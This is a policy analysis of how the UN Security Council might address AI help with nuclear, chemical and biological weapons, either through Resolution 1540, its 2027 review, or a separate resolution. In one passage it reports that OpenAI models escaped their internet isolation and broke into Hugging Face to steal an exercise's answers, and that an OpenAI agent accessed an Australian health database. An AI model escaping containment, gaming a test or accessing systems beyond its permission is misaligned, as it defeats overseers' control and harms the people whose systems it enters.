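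The Committee records each state's laws and measures in a table called the 1540 matrix. The Group of Experts prepares the entries, partly from states' reports, and the Committee approves them. According to the United Nations, an "X" means that the Committee considers a state to have taken required steps or cited a legal basis for them, but it does not mean that the state has fully met its obligations. A question mark means that the references may be irrelevant or incomplete, and a blank means only that nobody has supplied or found any information.

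An AI field would therefore create no duty and could not prove a violation. It would show which states had laws on AI assistance and which had reported nothing. That would help governments looking for laws to copy, and it might embarrass some non-reporting states into acting.

The Committee has revised the matrix template before. The UN 1540 Committee's *Working Group Meetings* records discussions of an options paper in March 2013 and of the conversion to a revised template in April 2014, so about a year is a fair estimate for another revision. Members discussed the template again in June, July and November 2025, ahead of the 2027 review.

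It may already be too late to add an AI field for that review. The experts have begun updating the matrices, and UNODA reports that states had until the end of May 2026 to send new information. Adding a field now would mean asking more than 190 governments another question. In March 2026, only six of the nine expert posts were filled.

Adding a field called "artificial intelligence" to the matrix would also raise a legal difficulty. The matrix covers the requirements of Resolution 1540, so the field would imply that AI regulation is one of them, and a member that rejects this reading would probably object. Members might accept a narrower question, such as whether a state's ban on assistance under paragraph 2 applies to help given by digital means. The question concerns a duty that states already have, and the answer would still show whether a state's law covers only physical supplies.

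### The 2027 comprehensive review

Under paragraph 3 of Resolution 2663, the coming review "should be held before December 2027", meaning by the end of November. The Committee must hold open consultations in New York and send the Council a report, which may include "recommendations on adjustments to the mandate". Members who want the Committee to work on AI can therefore propose it as one of these recommendations.

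Earlier reviews have usually led to a Council resolution, though not always on schedule.

| Review | When it was due | What happened | Resolution that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2009 | The Committee reviewed the first years of implementation | 1977 (April 2011) |
| 2016 | Before December 2016 | The Committee sent its final document on 9 December | 2325 (15 December 2016) |
| 2021–2022 | Before April 2021 | The pandemic delayed it, and open consultations took place in mid-2022 | 2663 (30 November 2022) |
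| 2027 | Before December 2027 | Preparations are under way | None yet |
| Final review of this mandate | Before 30 November 2032 | Not begun | None yet |

The 2016 review is the most encouraging precedent. The Committee's chair sent the final document, the UN Security Council's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016), only six days before the Council adopted Resolution 2325. Six days is hardly enough time to draft a resolution, so diplomats must have worked on both texts at once. States that want a resolution on AI to follow the 2027 review should probably circulate a draft by that summer.

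So far, AI does not seem to be a formal part of the preparations. In December 2025, the Committee adopted a paper on how to conduct the review, and in June 2026 the experts briefed UNODA's director on their progress. Neither UNODA nor Security Council Report mentions AI when describing this work. At the Council's annual briefing in March 2026, members stressed the resolution's importance at a time of rapid technological change, but that could refer to many things besides AI.

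The open consultations are a good opportunity to raise AI. In 2022 the Committee let all UN members propose practical improvements and invited selected speakers from industry, universities and non-governmental organisations. AI developers and biosecurity researchers could speak in 2027 if members agreed to invite them. The final report will still need consensus, and the Council may not act on its recommendations. If the review doesn't cover AI, the next review might not come until 2032.

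### What the Council has already said about technology

Members who want the Committee to discuss AI can cite two paragraphs that the Council has adopted twice. They first appeared as paragraphs 7 and 8 of Resolution 2325, which the UN recorded as adopted unanimously, and appear again almost unchanged as paragraphs 14 and 15 of Resolution 2663.

The first calls upon states to take into account "rapid advances in science and technology" when they implement Resolution 1540. The second asks the Committee to take note, "where relevant", of how the risks are changing, including non-State actors' use of such advances. AI is plainly such an advance, so it would be hard to argue that the Committee may not even discuss it. But a reluctant member could still dispute when AI is "relevant".

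Neither paragraph obliges states to regulate AI. One calls upon states only to take something into account, so even if a court read "calls upon" as binding, a government that considered AI and decided to do nothing would have complied. The other asks the Committee to take note of a risk but specifies no further action.

The UN Security Council came closer to a concrete instruction in Resolution 1887 (2009), where paragraph 27 urges states to take national measures "to control access to intangible transfers of technology". This is operative text, whereas the similar passage in Resolution 1977 is in the preamble, but the word "urges" still only encourages states to act.

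A presidential statement could be more specific. The Council's president issues such a statement on behalf of all the members, so every member has to accept the wording. The statement could say that AI assistance is a proliferation risk, that paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already covers people who knowingly give such help, and that the 2027 review should examine it. The Council could issue the statement within weeks if no member objected.

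The UN Security Council has already issued a statement on science in general, which expressed its "continued commitment to take into account scientific advances". Such broad wording changes very little, and is roughly what to expect when fifteen governments must agree on every word.

A presidential statement can still prepare the way for a binding resolution. The first document cited in Resolution 1540's preamble is a January 1992 statement, in which heads of state and government meeting in the Council said that UN members needed to prevent proliferation in all its aspects. The Council adopted Resolution 1540, which is binding and deals with non-State actors, twelve years later. A statement on AI could likewise give later negotiators agreed wording to build on, but it could not require any government to pass a law.

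### A minimal supplementary resolution

To impose a duty on every state, the Council has to adopt a resolution. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, leaves room for this. In paragraph 11, the Council expressed its intention to monitor implementation and to take "further decisions which may be required to this end".

A minimal supplementary resolution on AI could have four operative paragraphs. The Council would:

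1. affirm that the duty to prohibit assistance in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 applies whatever technology a person uses to give it;
2. decide that all states shall require providers of AI systems that could significantly help non-State actors obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to take appropriate effective measures against such help;
3. direct the 1540 Committee to record what states do and report to the Council within two years;
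4. decide that nothing in the new resolution changes the obligations or definitions in Resolution 1540.

"Affirm" is a better verb than "decide" for the first paragraph because it treats the duty to prohibit help given with AI as already part of the 2004 text. If the Council instead decided in 2027 that states must prohibit such help, a defence lawyer or a reluctant government could argue that states had no such duty before.

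The second paragraph contains the only new obligation. It would cover a careless company whose safeguards fail, which the present text probably does not. It would also require a developer that plans to publish a model's weights to act before release. The words "appropriate effective" come from Resolution 1540 and would let each government choose licensing, testing, liability or another approach, but they would remain as open to differing interpretations as they are now. The Council would have to define "providers" and "significantly help", or leave states to do so.

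The fourth paragraph keeps the entire 2004 text in force. The new duty would be added to the existing ones, and any new definitions would apply "for the purpose of this resolution only", the phrase the Council used in 2004. AI models would not become "related materials", so customs officers would not have to check for software at the border. A state that failed to regulate its AI companies would breach the new resolution without necessarily breaching the old one.

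The Council has built on Resolution 1540 in much the same way before. Resolutions 1977 and 2663 both begin their operative text by reiterating the Council's "decisions in and the requirements of resolution 1540", then add instructions for the Committee. The Council would not need to declare AI itself a threat to peace, because it has already found that the proliferation of these weapons is one, and the new duty would serve to prevent that proliferation.

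The proposed second paragraph would, however, go further than either of those resolutions. In both, the Council used "decides" for the Committee's mandate, reviews, reports and experts, and for keeping the matter on its own agenda, but used "calls upon", "encourages" or "urges" when it addressed states. A supplementary resolution with a binding rule on AI would take the same form as these renewals, but what it required of states would be closer to Resolution 1540 itself.

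Members can remove even mild proposals from a renewal text, as they did in 2022. Mexico, then the Committee's chair, proposed an annex on the responsibilities of the Group of Experts and a paragraph urging the equal participation of women. Russia objected to both, and they were dropped, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*. The United States said afterwards that one member had blocked efforts to make the Committee more effective. Russia's representative credited the unanimous vote to the flexibility of all members, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*.

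Neither of Mexico's proposals would have obliged a state to pass a law. A duty to regulate AI companies would require far more, especially of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Both countries have a veto, so either could block a resolution that a large majority supported. Russia did this in April 2024, when it vetoed a draft resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space, although thirteen members voted for it.

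Sponsors could turn the second paragraph from a requirement into a recommendation by writing that the Council "calls upon" states to require safeguards, instead of "decides" that they shall. The weaker text would probably be easier to pass and would still cover AI in more detail than Resolution 2663 does, but sponsors should not describe it as a ban.

### Rewriting the definitions

The Council could instead amend Resolution 1540. This would require the same vote as a supplementary resolution but would be harder to negotiate, because it would reopen the text that states accepted in 2004.

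The definition of related materials is the most likely target for an amendment. If the Council only added "AI models" after "technology", the amendment would achieve almost nothing, because model weights can already count as technology and the listing requirement would remain.

If the Council also removed the listing requirement for AI, paragraph 3 would cover any model that "could be used" in developing a weapon, which arguably includes many general-purpose models. States would then have to account for and secure even models that people worldwide have already downloaded, which is impossible. The Council could avoid this by adding a capability threshold, but it would then be writing a special rule for AI, which would fit more naturally in a supplementary resolution.

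Nicolini favours a much larger revision, the first of two options for closing the gap. The revision would add AI, autonomous systems, machine-learning algorithms, AI-enabled weapons and "cyber-AI tools" to the definitions, and extend the resolution to digital routes of proliferation. States would have to pass laws on AI-enabled weapons and report on private AI development that affects national security. The Committee would receive a wider mandate to match.

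Nicolini sees three advantages in this option. It would use a framework that already covers the whole world, rely on obligations that states understand, and avoid the political complications of drafting a new resolution. But technologically advanced states would probably resist it, and it could stretch the resolution beyond its original purpose.

The first advantage is real, since the Committee, the reporting system and the national contact points all exist. The second is only partly convincing. Officials understand what it means to license a chemical export, but few have reported on private AI development. The third is mostly illusory, because the Council can amend a resolution only by adopting another one. Diplomats would still have to negotiate a draft, find nine votes and avoid a veto, and they would be negotiating over definitions on which many countries have based their laws.

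Nicolini's option also covers more than AI assistance. Its definition of an AI-enabled weapon includes armed drones, cyber-intrusion tools and battlefield-management systems, most of which have nothing to do with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Adding them would turn Resolution 1540 into a general instrument on military technology, which would make the resistance Nicolini expects much easier to justify. The advantages Nicolini claims for using the existing framework would apply just as well to a short supplementary resolution limited to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

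## What would a separate AI resolution add, and who has called for one?

A separate resolution would let the Council write rules for AI developers without fitting them into a text about terrorists and controlled goods. It could also cover governments' own weapons programmes and AI systems that escape human control, neither of which belongs naturally under Resolution 1540. But the Council would have to agree on definitions and perhaps set up a committee, a team of experts and a reporting system, all of which the 1540 framework already has.

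Few people have proposed a separate AI resolution. Nicolini has proposed one, but for emerging technology in general. The three AI executives and one scientist who addressed the Council in September 2026 asked for agreements, standards and ways to report incidents, but press accounts do not record any of them asking for a resolution. At the same meeting the United States, which has a veto, rejected global controls on AI.

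### What the Council could include

Extending Resolution 1540 would need the same vote as adopting a separate resolution, and the Council could legally put any of the rules below in either. But the 1540 Committee's reports, experts and national contacts all deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. One extra duty for AI companies to prevent help with those weapons would fit this work, and much better than a full set of rules for AI developers would.

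States' duties under Resolution 1540 concern people who help weapon makers and items on lists. A separate resolution could base duties on what an AI model can do. It might cover any model that, in tests with its safeguards off, significantly helps a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, which is roughly Anthropic's lower threshold. The developer's home state would then have to make the company test new models before release, protect their weights, block dangerous requests and report failures.

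This approach would cover a dangerous new model without anyone having to amend a list, but it is harder to apply. A government needs people who can run the tests competently, and a model that looks safe when tested may not be safe a few months later, after users have connected it to new laboratory software. The Council would probably have to state the threshold in general terms and leave the testing to national authorities.

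A separate resolution could also forbid governments from using AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. Treaties already ban most states from developing those weapons by any means, so the rule would matter mainly for the few that haven't joined those treaties. The five permanent members of the Security Council all have nuclear weapons, and they are very unlikely to vote for a rule against using AI in their own nuclear programmes.

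Loss of control is even further from the subject of Resolution 1540. In July 2026, models built by OpenAI got around the barriers meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they were working on. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained in an article edited by Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, that this was one of the incidents that led France to call the September meeting. Nobody involved was trying to make a weapon of mass destruction, so neither Resolution 1540 nor a supplementary resolution limited to those weapons would apply.

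Including loss of control would, however, require an extra legal step. A separate resolution on AI and weapons of mass destruction could rely on the Council's 2004 finding that the proliferation of these weapons threatens the peace, but a resolution on AI systems that escape control would need a new finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter. *Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation about how the Council deals with AI in conflict, lists the unclear relationship between AI and Article 39 as one of five gaps in the Council's work.

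France argued in September that AI makes dual-use expertise easier to get in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The biological and chemical parts of this argument fit the 2004 finding, but the cyber part does not.

A separate resolution would also change reporting. States' reports under Resolution 1540 describe laws and measures, and a report that arrives a year late does little harm. A separate resolution could ask for reports on models, covering the results of developers' safety tests, and for incident reports, which are useful only if they arrive within days. On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A duty to report incidents could require the developer's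 home state to warn the affected country as soon as it learned of the incident.

A detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen would be useful to an attacker, and American and Chinese companies would not want the other country's government to read their test results. States would therefore probably agree to submit only short summaries and withhold the technical details.

### Nicolini's second option

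Nicolini calls a new Security Council resolution on emerging technologies the more ambitious of the two options. The Council would use it to:

- settle what counts as an AI-enabled weapon;
- bring software and algorithms with both civilian and military uses under regulation;
- make governments restrict who can train AI on cloud computers;
- put private AI developers under some form of international supervision;
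- lay down how far humans must oversee AI systems;
- set rules on data and training for models that matter militarily.

Nicolini also suggests ways to monitor compliance, including software audits, oversight of access to cloud computing, and the submission of model cards (short documents that describe a model's abilities and limits).

Nicolini argues that a new resolution would suit present threats and avoid distorting the structure of Resolution 1540, but would need consensus in the Council and could take years to negotiate. The concern about distortion is sound, since rules on cloud computing would fit poorly with rules on border checks and stores of toxins. Nicolini overstates the need for consensus, however, because a resolution can pass without the support of as many as six members, provided no permanent member votes against it.

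The proposal gives only limited support to a resolution on AI and weapons of mass destruction. None of its six elements deals specifically with helping someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, a subject that Nicolini's study leaves out. Controls on cloud computing might affect who can train a powerful model, but they would not stop an already trained chatbot from answering a dangerous question. Diplomats could borrow parts of the proposal, but they would have to write the resolution's central duty themselves.

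### Three possible forms

A binding resolution with its own committee would largely copy the 1540 system. The Council would have to agree on the committee's mandate and working rules and recruit its experts, and the General Assembly would have to approve the funding. Governments would have to name contacts and learn a new reporting format. These steps can take a long time. Nearly 22 years after the Council adopted Resolution 1540, some states had still not sent a first report and a third of the expert posts were empty.

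The Center on International Cooperation doubts that the Council could create a dedicated body on AI, arguing that this would require a degree of consensus among the permanent members that "does not currently exist". It recommends adapting the Council's existing bodies instead. Its argument concerns AI and conflict in general, so a committee limited to AI and biological weapons might be easier to agree on. But such a committee would also add the least to what the 1540 Committee could do itself.

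The Council could instead impose duties without creating a committee. It could oblige states to require safeguards from AI companies, ask the Secretary-General for an annual report, and meet to discuss each one. One member suggested something similar at an informal meeting in April 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The member thought the whole Council could periodically review the threats from new technologies, as it had at times told its committees to do.

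This form is cheaper, and reluctant governments would have less international oversight to object to. But nobody would review each country's laws, as the 1540 experts do, so a government that did nothing might never have to explain why. If the Council gave that review to the 1540 Committee, the result would be very similar to a supplementary resolution.

The least demanding form is a non-binding first resolution. The Council would recognise the danger, call upon states to require safeguards and invite them to share information about incidents. It could also try out definitions before any government had to enforce them. A presidential statement could contain much the same text, but every Council member would have to agree to it.

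The Council can find it difficult to agree on even soft wording about technology. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks, partly over new language on technology. A non-binding resolution might also end up being the only one, because governments that dislike binding rules could cite it as proof that the Council had already acted.

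The table estimates what each form would need, with the 1540 system as a yardstick.

| What it needs | Binding, with a new committee | Binding, without one | Non-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Fifteen members, a chair and working rules | None; the Council holds a yearly meeting | None |
| Experts | A new group, perhaps as large as the nine posts for 1540 | A few UN staff or outside advisers | Existing UN staff |
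| Budget | Salaries, meetings, translation and travel every year | Staff time for an annual report | Little or nothing |
| Reporting format | A new table of duties, plus forms for models and incidents | A questionnaire, plus a form for incidents | Voluntary letters |
| National contacts | One in every state, quickly reachable for incidents | The same, if states must report incidents | Only in states that volunteer |
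| Overlap with 1540 | Duties, definitions, reports and experts | Duties and definitions | Mostly definitions |

### Duplication and conflicting definitions

A state that punishes people for using a chatbot to help a terrorist make a biological weapon is already carrying out paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540. If a separate resolution required the same law, the state would have to report on it twice. This would be only a nuisance for a large foreign ministry, but a small one, where a single official may handle every weapons treaty, might never write the second report.

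Conflicting definitions would do more damage. If an AI resolution used "terrorists" where Resolution 1540 uses "non-State actor", a government scientist who secretly made a pathogen with an AI design tool and sold it for money would fall under Resolution 1540 but perhaps not under the newer text. The new resolution might also require states to forbid only "intentional" help. A company that knew a customer was making a weapon, but kept the account open only for the fees, would be providing assistance on the most natural reading of Resolution 1540. Its government could argue that the Council had since chosen a narrower rule.

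A separate resolution could also bring model weights under Resolution 1540 through national control lists, even if its drafters did not intend this. If it required states to license exports of certain model weights, many governments would do so by adding the weights to their existing lists. Any listed weights that could be used for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon would then count as "related materials" under Resolution 1540, and all the duties in paragraph 3 of that resolution would apply to them.

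The two resolutions would also overlap on drones. Nicolini's definition of AI-enabled weapons includes armed drones, and a self-steering drone built specially to spread a chemical agent is already a means of delivery under Resolution 1540. One set of officials might report it to the AI committee as an AI-enabled weapon, and another might report it to the 1540 Committee as a delivery system. If both committees had the same fifteen members, they would probably not formally contradict each other, but their experts could easily assess the same law differently.

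Careful drafting would remove most of these problems. The Council could copy the 1540 definitions word for word wherever the two texts overlap, state that the new resolution does not change the old one, and let governments send a single report to both bodies. The new resolution would still need to define AI systems, developers and incidents, but these definitions would not conflict with Resolution 1540, which has no equivalent terms.

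The Council could also avoid duplication by limiting the separate resolution to what Resolution 1540 leaves out, such as state programmes, loss of control and the reporting of incidents. But state programmes and loss of control are probably the hardest of these for the permanent members to accept. A separate resolution on terrorists and biological weapons would have a better chance of passing, but it would mostly duplicate a supplementary one.

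### The Council's earlier meetings on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 under a British presidency. The United States convened the second in December 2024, and South Korea convened a high-level debate in September 2025. Members also organised informal meetings in December 2023 (on disinformation and hate speech) and April 2025. Security Council Report lists one agreed text from this period, an October 2024 presidential statement on science and technology in general. In a joint statement on 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece recognised serious risks from irresponsible use of AI and promised to keep following the subject. The Stimson Center observes that the four countries took no position on AI governance, which reflected divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in it.

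Those divisions were already visible in August 2025. Some members thought the Council had to keep up with technology to prevent threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia in particular worried about pre-empting the results of separate UN talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons.

### What the speakers proposed on 23 September 2026

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the four outside speakers' proposals. The speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. The last column of the table is an assessment of how well each proposal would fit under Resolution 1540.

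| Proposal | Who made it | Would it fit under Resolution 1540? |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Largely, for people outside government |
| Systems that let states assess advanced models and verify commitments | Amodei | Only for models' ability to help with weapons |
| Common standards for testing models and assessing risks | Amodei, Altman | Only for tests of weapons risks |
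| A shared way to report AI incidents | Bengio, Altman, Amodei | Only for incidents involving these weapons |
| Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Bengio | Mostly not |
| Secure channels for sharing new threats and vulnerabilities | Altman | Mostly not |
| Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents did | Delangue | Mostly not |

Bengio also called for licensing of the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc. A state could use licences to carry out a duty under Resolution 1540, but a general licensing system would go far beyond weapons.

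Most of these proposals could take the form of a treaty, an agreement between a few governments or a technical standard. The closest to a request for Council rules came from Amodei and Altman, who wanted countries to set safeguards of some kind through the Security Council, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei also argued that misuse and loss of control were serious enough for the Council and should not be left only to economic and technology ministries. These statements support Council involvement but do not amount to support for a separate resolution, let alone a new committee.

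Amodei's proposed ban is the closest of his three proposals to the subject of Resolution 1540, but how much it would add depends on whom it binds, which the press accounts do not make clear. A ban on people using AI to make biological weapons would mostly repeat paragraph 2 of the resolution, and a ban aimed at governments would mostly repeat the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Requiring AI companies to prevent such use would create a substantial new duty, but a supplementary resolution could do that just as well. Amodei's other two proposals, on verification and common testing standards, are a stronger reason for a separate text because they also deal with loss of control.

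### What the permanent members said

The United States was the most hostile. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he said Washington completely rejected any attempt to build a globalist system for controlling superintelligence. He also said countries should develop their own rules and their own ability to understand the technology.

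Kratsios was warning against bodies like a new UN committee with power to examine AI models. The United States would be less certain to veto a short text that only required each state to outlaw AI help with biological weapons. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so Washington accepts some international commitments on AI, though a deal two governments negotiate for themselves is easier to accept than a duty the Council imposes on everyone.

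China took almost the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against major powers seeking "digital hegemony", and China wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This is encouraging for supporters of a separate resolution, though "a UN framework" could just as well mean the General Assembly. Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models. China could therefore object to a resolution that restricted publishing the weights of powerful models, even if it liked the rest.

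Russia's deputy ambassador said that the first step in reducing AI risks was to ensure human control, that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue had to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). These conditions fit poorly with the Council, where fifteen states can bind the rest by a vote. A resolution that left the choice of measures to governments would come closest to meeting them.

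France and the United Kingdom were much more favourable to international rules. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged countries to draw up rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI, and compared the task with regulating atomic energy. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the AI executives' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". But he planned to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. In the accounts of the meeting, neither minister asked for a Council resolution.

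Some elected members might vote for a separate resolution. Liberia's ambassador argued that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", while warning against both too much regulation and too little. Interest in AI is also high among UN members generally. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from only five statements four years earlier. Sponsors could perhaps find nine votes, but they would still have to persuade the United States and Russia not to veto the resolution.

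### What followed

The next steps on public record were two meetings: the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, and on 24 November the Council discussed how AI and drones are changing war. The UN's key facts for the second meeting, in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), mention the expert group but no draft resolution on AI. They also record that a push by around 100 countries to negotiate a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons had fallen short in Geneva the week before. The expert group could work on definitions, but because it is informal, it cannot impose duties.

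After a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged UN members to draw up a broader multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with a credible and independent monitoring mechanism (Xinhua, *Guterres appelle à la mise en place d'un cadre multilatéral*, 2026). He appealed to member states in general, and the report does not mention the Security Council. If they took up his appeal, the framework would be due in November 2027, when the 1540 Committee's comprehensive review is also due.

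## What did the Council do when earlier threats outgrew an existing mandate?

The Security Council has both created new bodies and extended existing ones. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540 and set up a new committee, although its Counter-Terrorism Committee already dealt with weapons reaching terrorists. It later added incitement, foreign fighters and airline passenger data to the Counter-Terrorism Committee's work. In 2011 it split a sanctions committee in two, and in 2015 it widened one half to cover a new group. In general, the Council created a new body when the existing one targeted the wrong people, and extended an existing one when the same kind of people adopted new methods or a new name.

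### 2004: a new committee for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, obliging all states to act against terrorism. In paragraph 4, it noted the close connection between terrorism and the illegal movement of nuclear, chemical and biological materials (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004). Paragraph 2 went further and required states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. Germany quoted that duty at the open debate on 22 April 2004 (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, 2004).

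The Council also had a Counter-Terrorism Committee of all fifteen members that monitored how states carried out Resolution 1373. The Council could have added some duties for states on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and left the follow-up to that committee. Mexico came closest to suggesting this when it told the Council that it doubted the need for a new committee, because the Counter-Terrorism Committee's work already included cutting off all kinds of weapons to terrorists. Pakistan called a new committee unnecessary, and Indonesia thought the UN Secretariat could do the work. India complained that the Council's earlier resolutions on terrorism had produced repetitive reports and burdensome bureaucracy without matching results.

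No sponsor explained in the debate why they had not enlarged the counter-terrorism mandate instead. The most likely reason is that the problem was wider than terrorism. According to Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network had led diplomats to see non-State actors as suppliers as well as buyers. The resolution's definition of a non-State actor therefore covers those acting from any motive, including profit.

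The preamble mentions terrorists, including those on the Council's Al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions list, but Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read this as showing only the Council's main focus. The resolution also covers ordinary companies and exports to governments, so a counter-terrorism body would have been an odd place to discuss matters such as a machine-tool maker's export licence.

The timing was also bad for adding nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to the Counter-Terrorism Committee's mandate, because diplomats were still rebuilding the committee. In March 2004 its chairman, the Spanish ambassador Inocencio Arias, said that its procedures and structures needed rethinking because it had taken on a more active role, according to UN News' *Security Council hears proposal to revitalize UN Counter-Terrorism Committee*. Nearly 30 speakers supported a plan to strengthen it, the United Nations'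 *Committee Chairman Stresses Need For New Procedures, Structures* reported. Later that month the Council approved a new body with its own staff to support the committee.

This evidence is circumstantial, but Arias's own position supports the same conclusion. Speaking for Spain in the April debate, he described the draft on weapons of mass destruction as a continuation of Resolution 1373, but he supported a separate committee with functions very similar to those of the one he chaired. If he had wanted his own committee to take on the work, he could have said so then.

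The sponsors may never have seriously compared the two options, because the argument was mostly about whether to have a committee at all. Merav Datan's 2005 history of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 describes a British paper from early 2003 that drew lessons from the Counter-Terrorism Committee and proposed a Counter-Proliferation Committee. EU governments generally liked the idea, but the United States resisted any follow-up body until two weeks before the vote. Until late March, the drafts had states reporting to the Council's president or the Secretary-General. Once the United States accepted a committee, creating a new one was also the familiar choice. ISS's *African perspectives on countering weapons of mass destruction* (2008) notes that the Council had set one up for each of its two big earlier resolutions on terrorism, 1267 and 1373.

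The new committee started slowly. In December 2004 its chair told the UN Security Council that it had spent the past six months mainly on becoming operational. It had learned from similar bodies, but its subject was more complex and sensitive than theirs. By spring 2005 it had hired four of an expected eight experts and received 112 national reports, according to Datan. That number of reports was respectable for a resolution that many governments had criticised. Even Pakistan voted for the resolution and told the Council that it appreciated the sponsors' "serious efforts".

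Cooperation was still weaker than under Resolution 1373. Every UN member sent the Counter-Terrorism Committee a first report within about two years, but a few have not sent one to the 1540 Committee after more than two decades. Resolution 1373 followed an attack that had killed almost 3,000 people, and most governments find a report on terrorism easier to write than one on pathogens and reactor parts. These differences probably explain more of the gap than the separate committee does.

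Small states soon felt the burden of a second reporting system. At a Council debate in February 2007, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru said that small states could find reporting difficult. Japan and Pakistan thought the 1540 Committee had reached the limit of its capacity for assistance and expertise, according to Reaching Critical Will. Its staff hardly grew in response. Crail's *UN Bolsters WMD Nonproliferation Body* reported that the Committee had eight experts when the Council extended its mandate by ten years in 2011. It had expected to have the same number in 2005.

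Creating a separate committee also did not end the overlap that Mexico had worried about, and officials still had to coordinate the two subjects. The International Peace Institute's *Expert Group of the 1540 Committee* (2012), part of a directory of counter-terrorism bodies, lists the 1540 experts as members of two joint UN working groups, one on terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction and one on border management.

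### The Counter-Terrorism Committee: more duties for an existing body

When terrorists changed their methods, the Council gave an existing committee more work. After the London bombings of July 2005, it adopted Resolution 1624, which called upon states to prohibit incitement to terrorism. It told the Counter-Terrorism Committee to raise the subject in its existing discussions with governments instead of creating a separate committee on incitement.

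In 2014, people were travelling to Syria and Iraq to join ISIL, also known as Islamic State. In Resolution 2178, the Council required states to make it a serious crime to travel abroad for terrorism, or to pay for or organise such travel. By 2017, many of these fighters were returning home or moving elsewhere, and in Resolution 2396 the Council required states to build systems for checking passengers, using watch lists, biometric data and airline records. The Council gave the Counter-Terrorism Committee and its staff the job of monitoring how states carried out both resolutions.

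The rules for airlines are a close precedent for a supplementary resolution on AI. In 2014 the Council called upon states to make airlines send passenger details to the authorities in advance, and in 2017 it made this mandatory. It required governments to regulate a private industry that had little to do with the original resolution, without creating a new committee. A duty on states to make AI companies prevent assistance with weapons would have the same structure, and the Council could likewise begin with a recommendation and make it binding later.

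But the airline rules were much easier to write because airlines already collected the data and the UN's aviation agency had standards for passing it on. AI developers have no equivalent international standard for deciding when a model helps a weapon maker too much. A Council duty on AI would therefore leave more to each government's judgement, at least at first.

The Counter-Terrorism Committee also had far more people to absorb new work than the 1540 Committee, which has nine expert posts. The Council approved the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate in March 2004, though it did not become fully operational until December 2005. The Directorate has had around 40 staff, about half of them lawyers, and it visits countries with their consent to see how they apply the rules. Adding a subject to the 1540 Committee's mandate without adding expert posts would be very different from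 adding foreign fighters to the Directorate's work.

Enlarging the counter-terrorism mandate harmed human rights. The Council never agreed on a binding definition of terrorism to go with the duties it imposed, and UN human rights experts have repeatedly warned that governments use broad counter-terrorism laws against journalists and political opponents. Governments could similarly misuse a vague duty to prevent dangerous AI assistance, for example by citing it to shut down a chatbot that answers questions about their own chemical accidents.

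Some of the growth came outside resolutions. In October 2022 the Counter-Terrorism Committee met in Mumbai and New Delhi and adopted the Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text on terrorists' use of new technology. It dealt mainly with the internet and social media, new ways of moving money, and drones. The members also promised non-binding guiding principles, and adopted those on drones in December 2023 and those on financial technology in January 2025.

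The Delhi Declaration shows that a committee can take up a new technology without asking the Council for a new mandate. This was easier because the Council had already asked states, in Resolution 1373 (2001), to share information about terrorists' use of communications technologies. The Council's later language on rapid advances in science gives the 1540 Committee a comparable basis, but it too needs consensus.

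Agreement has not become easier over time. According to Global Issues, talks over the presidential statement of September 2026 were reportedly tense and concerned both references to specific groups and the new language on technology. The Council was due to adopt the statement at a meeting marking 25 years since the 11 September attacks, where members also expected to hear about militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit people and plan attacks.

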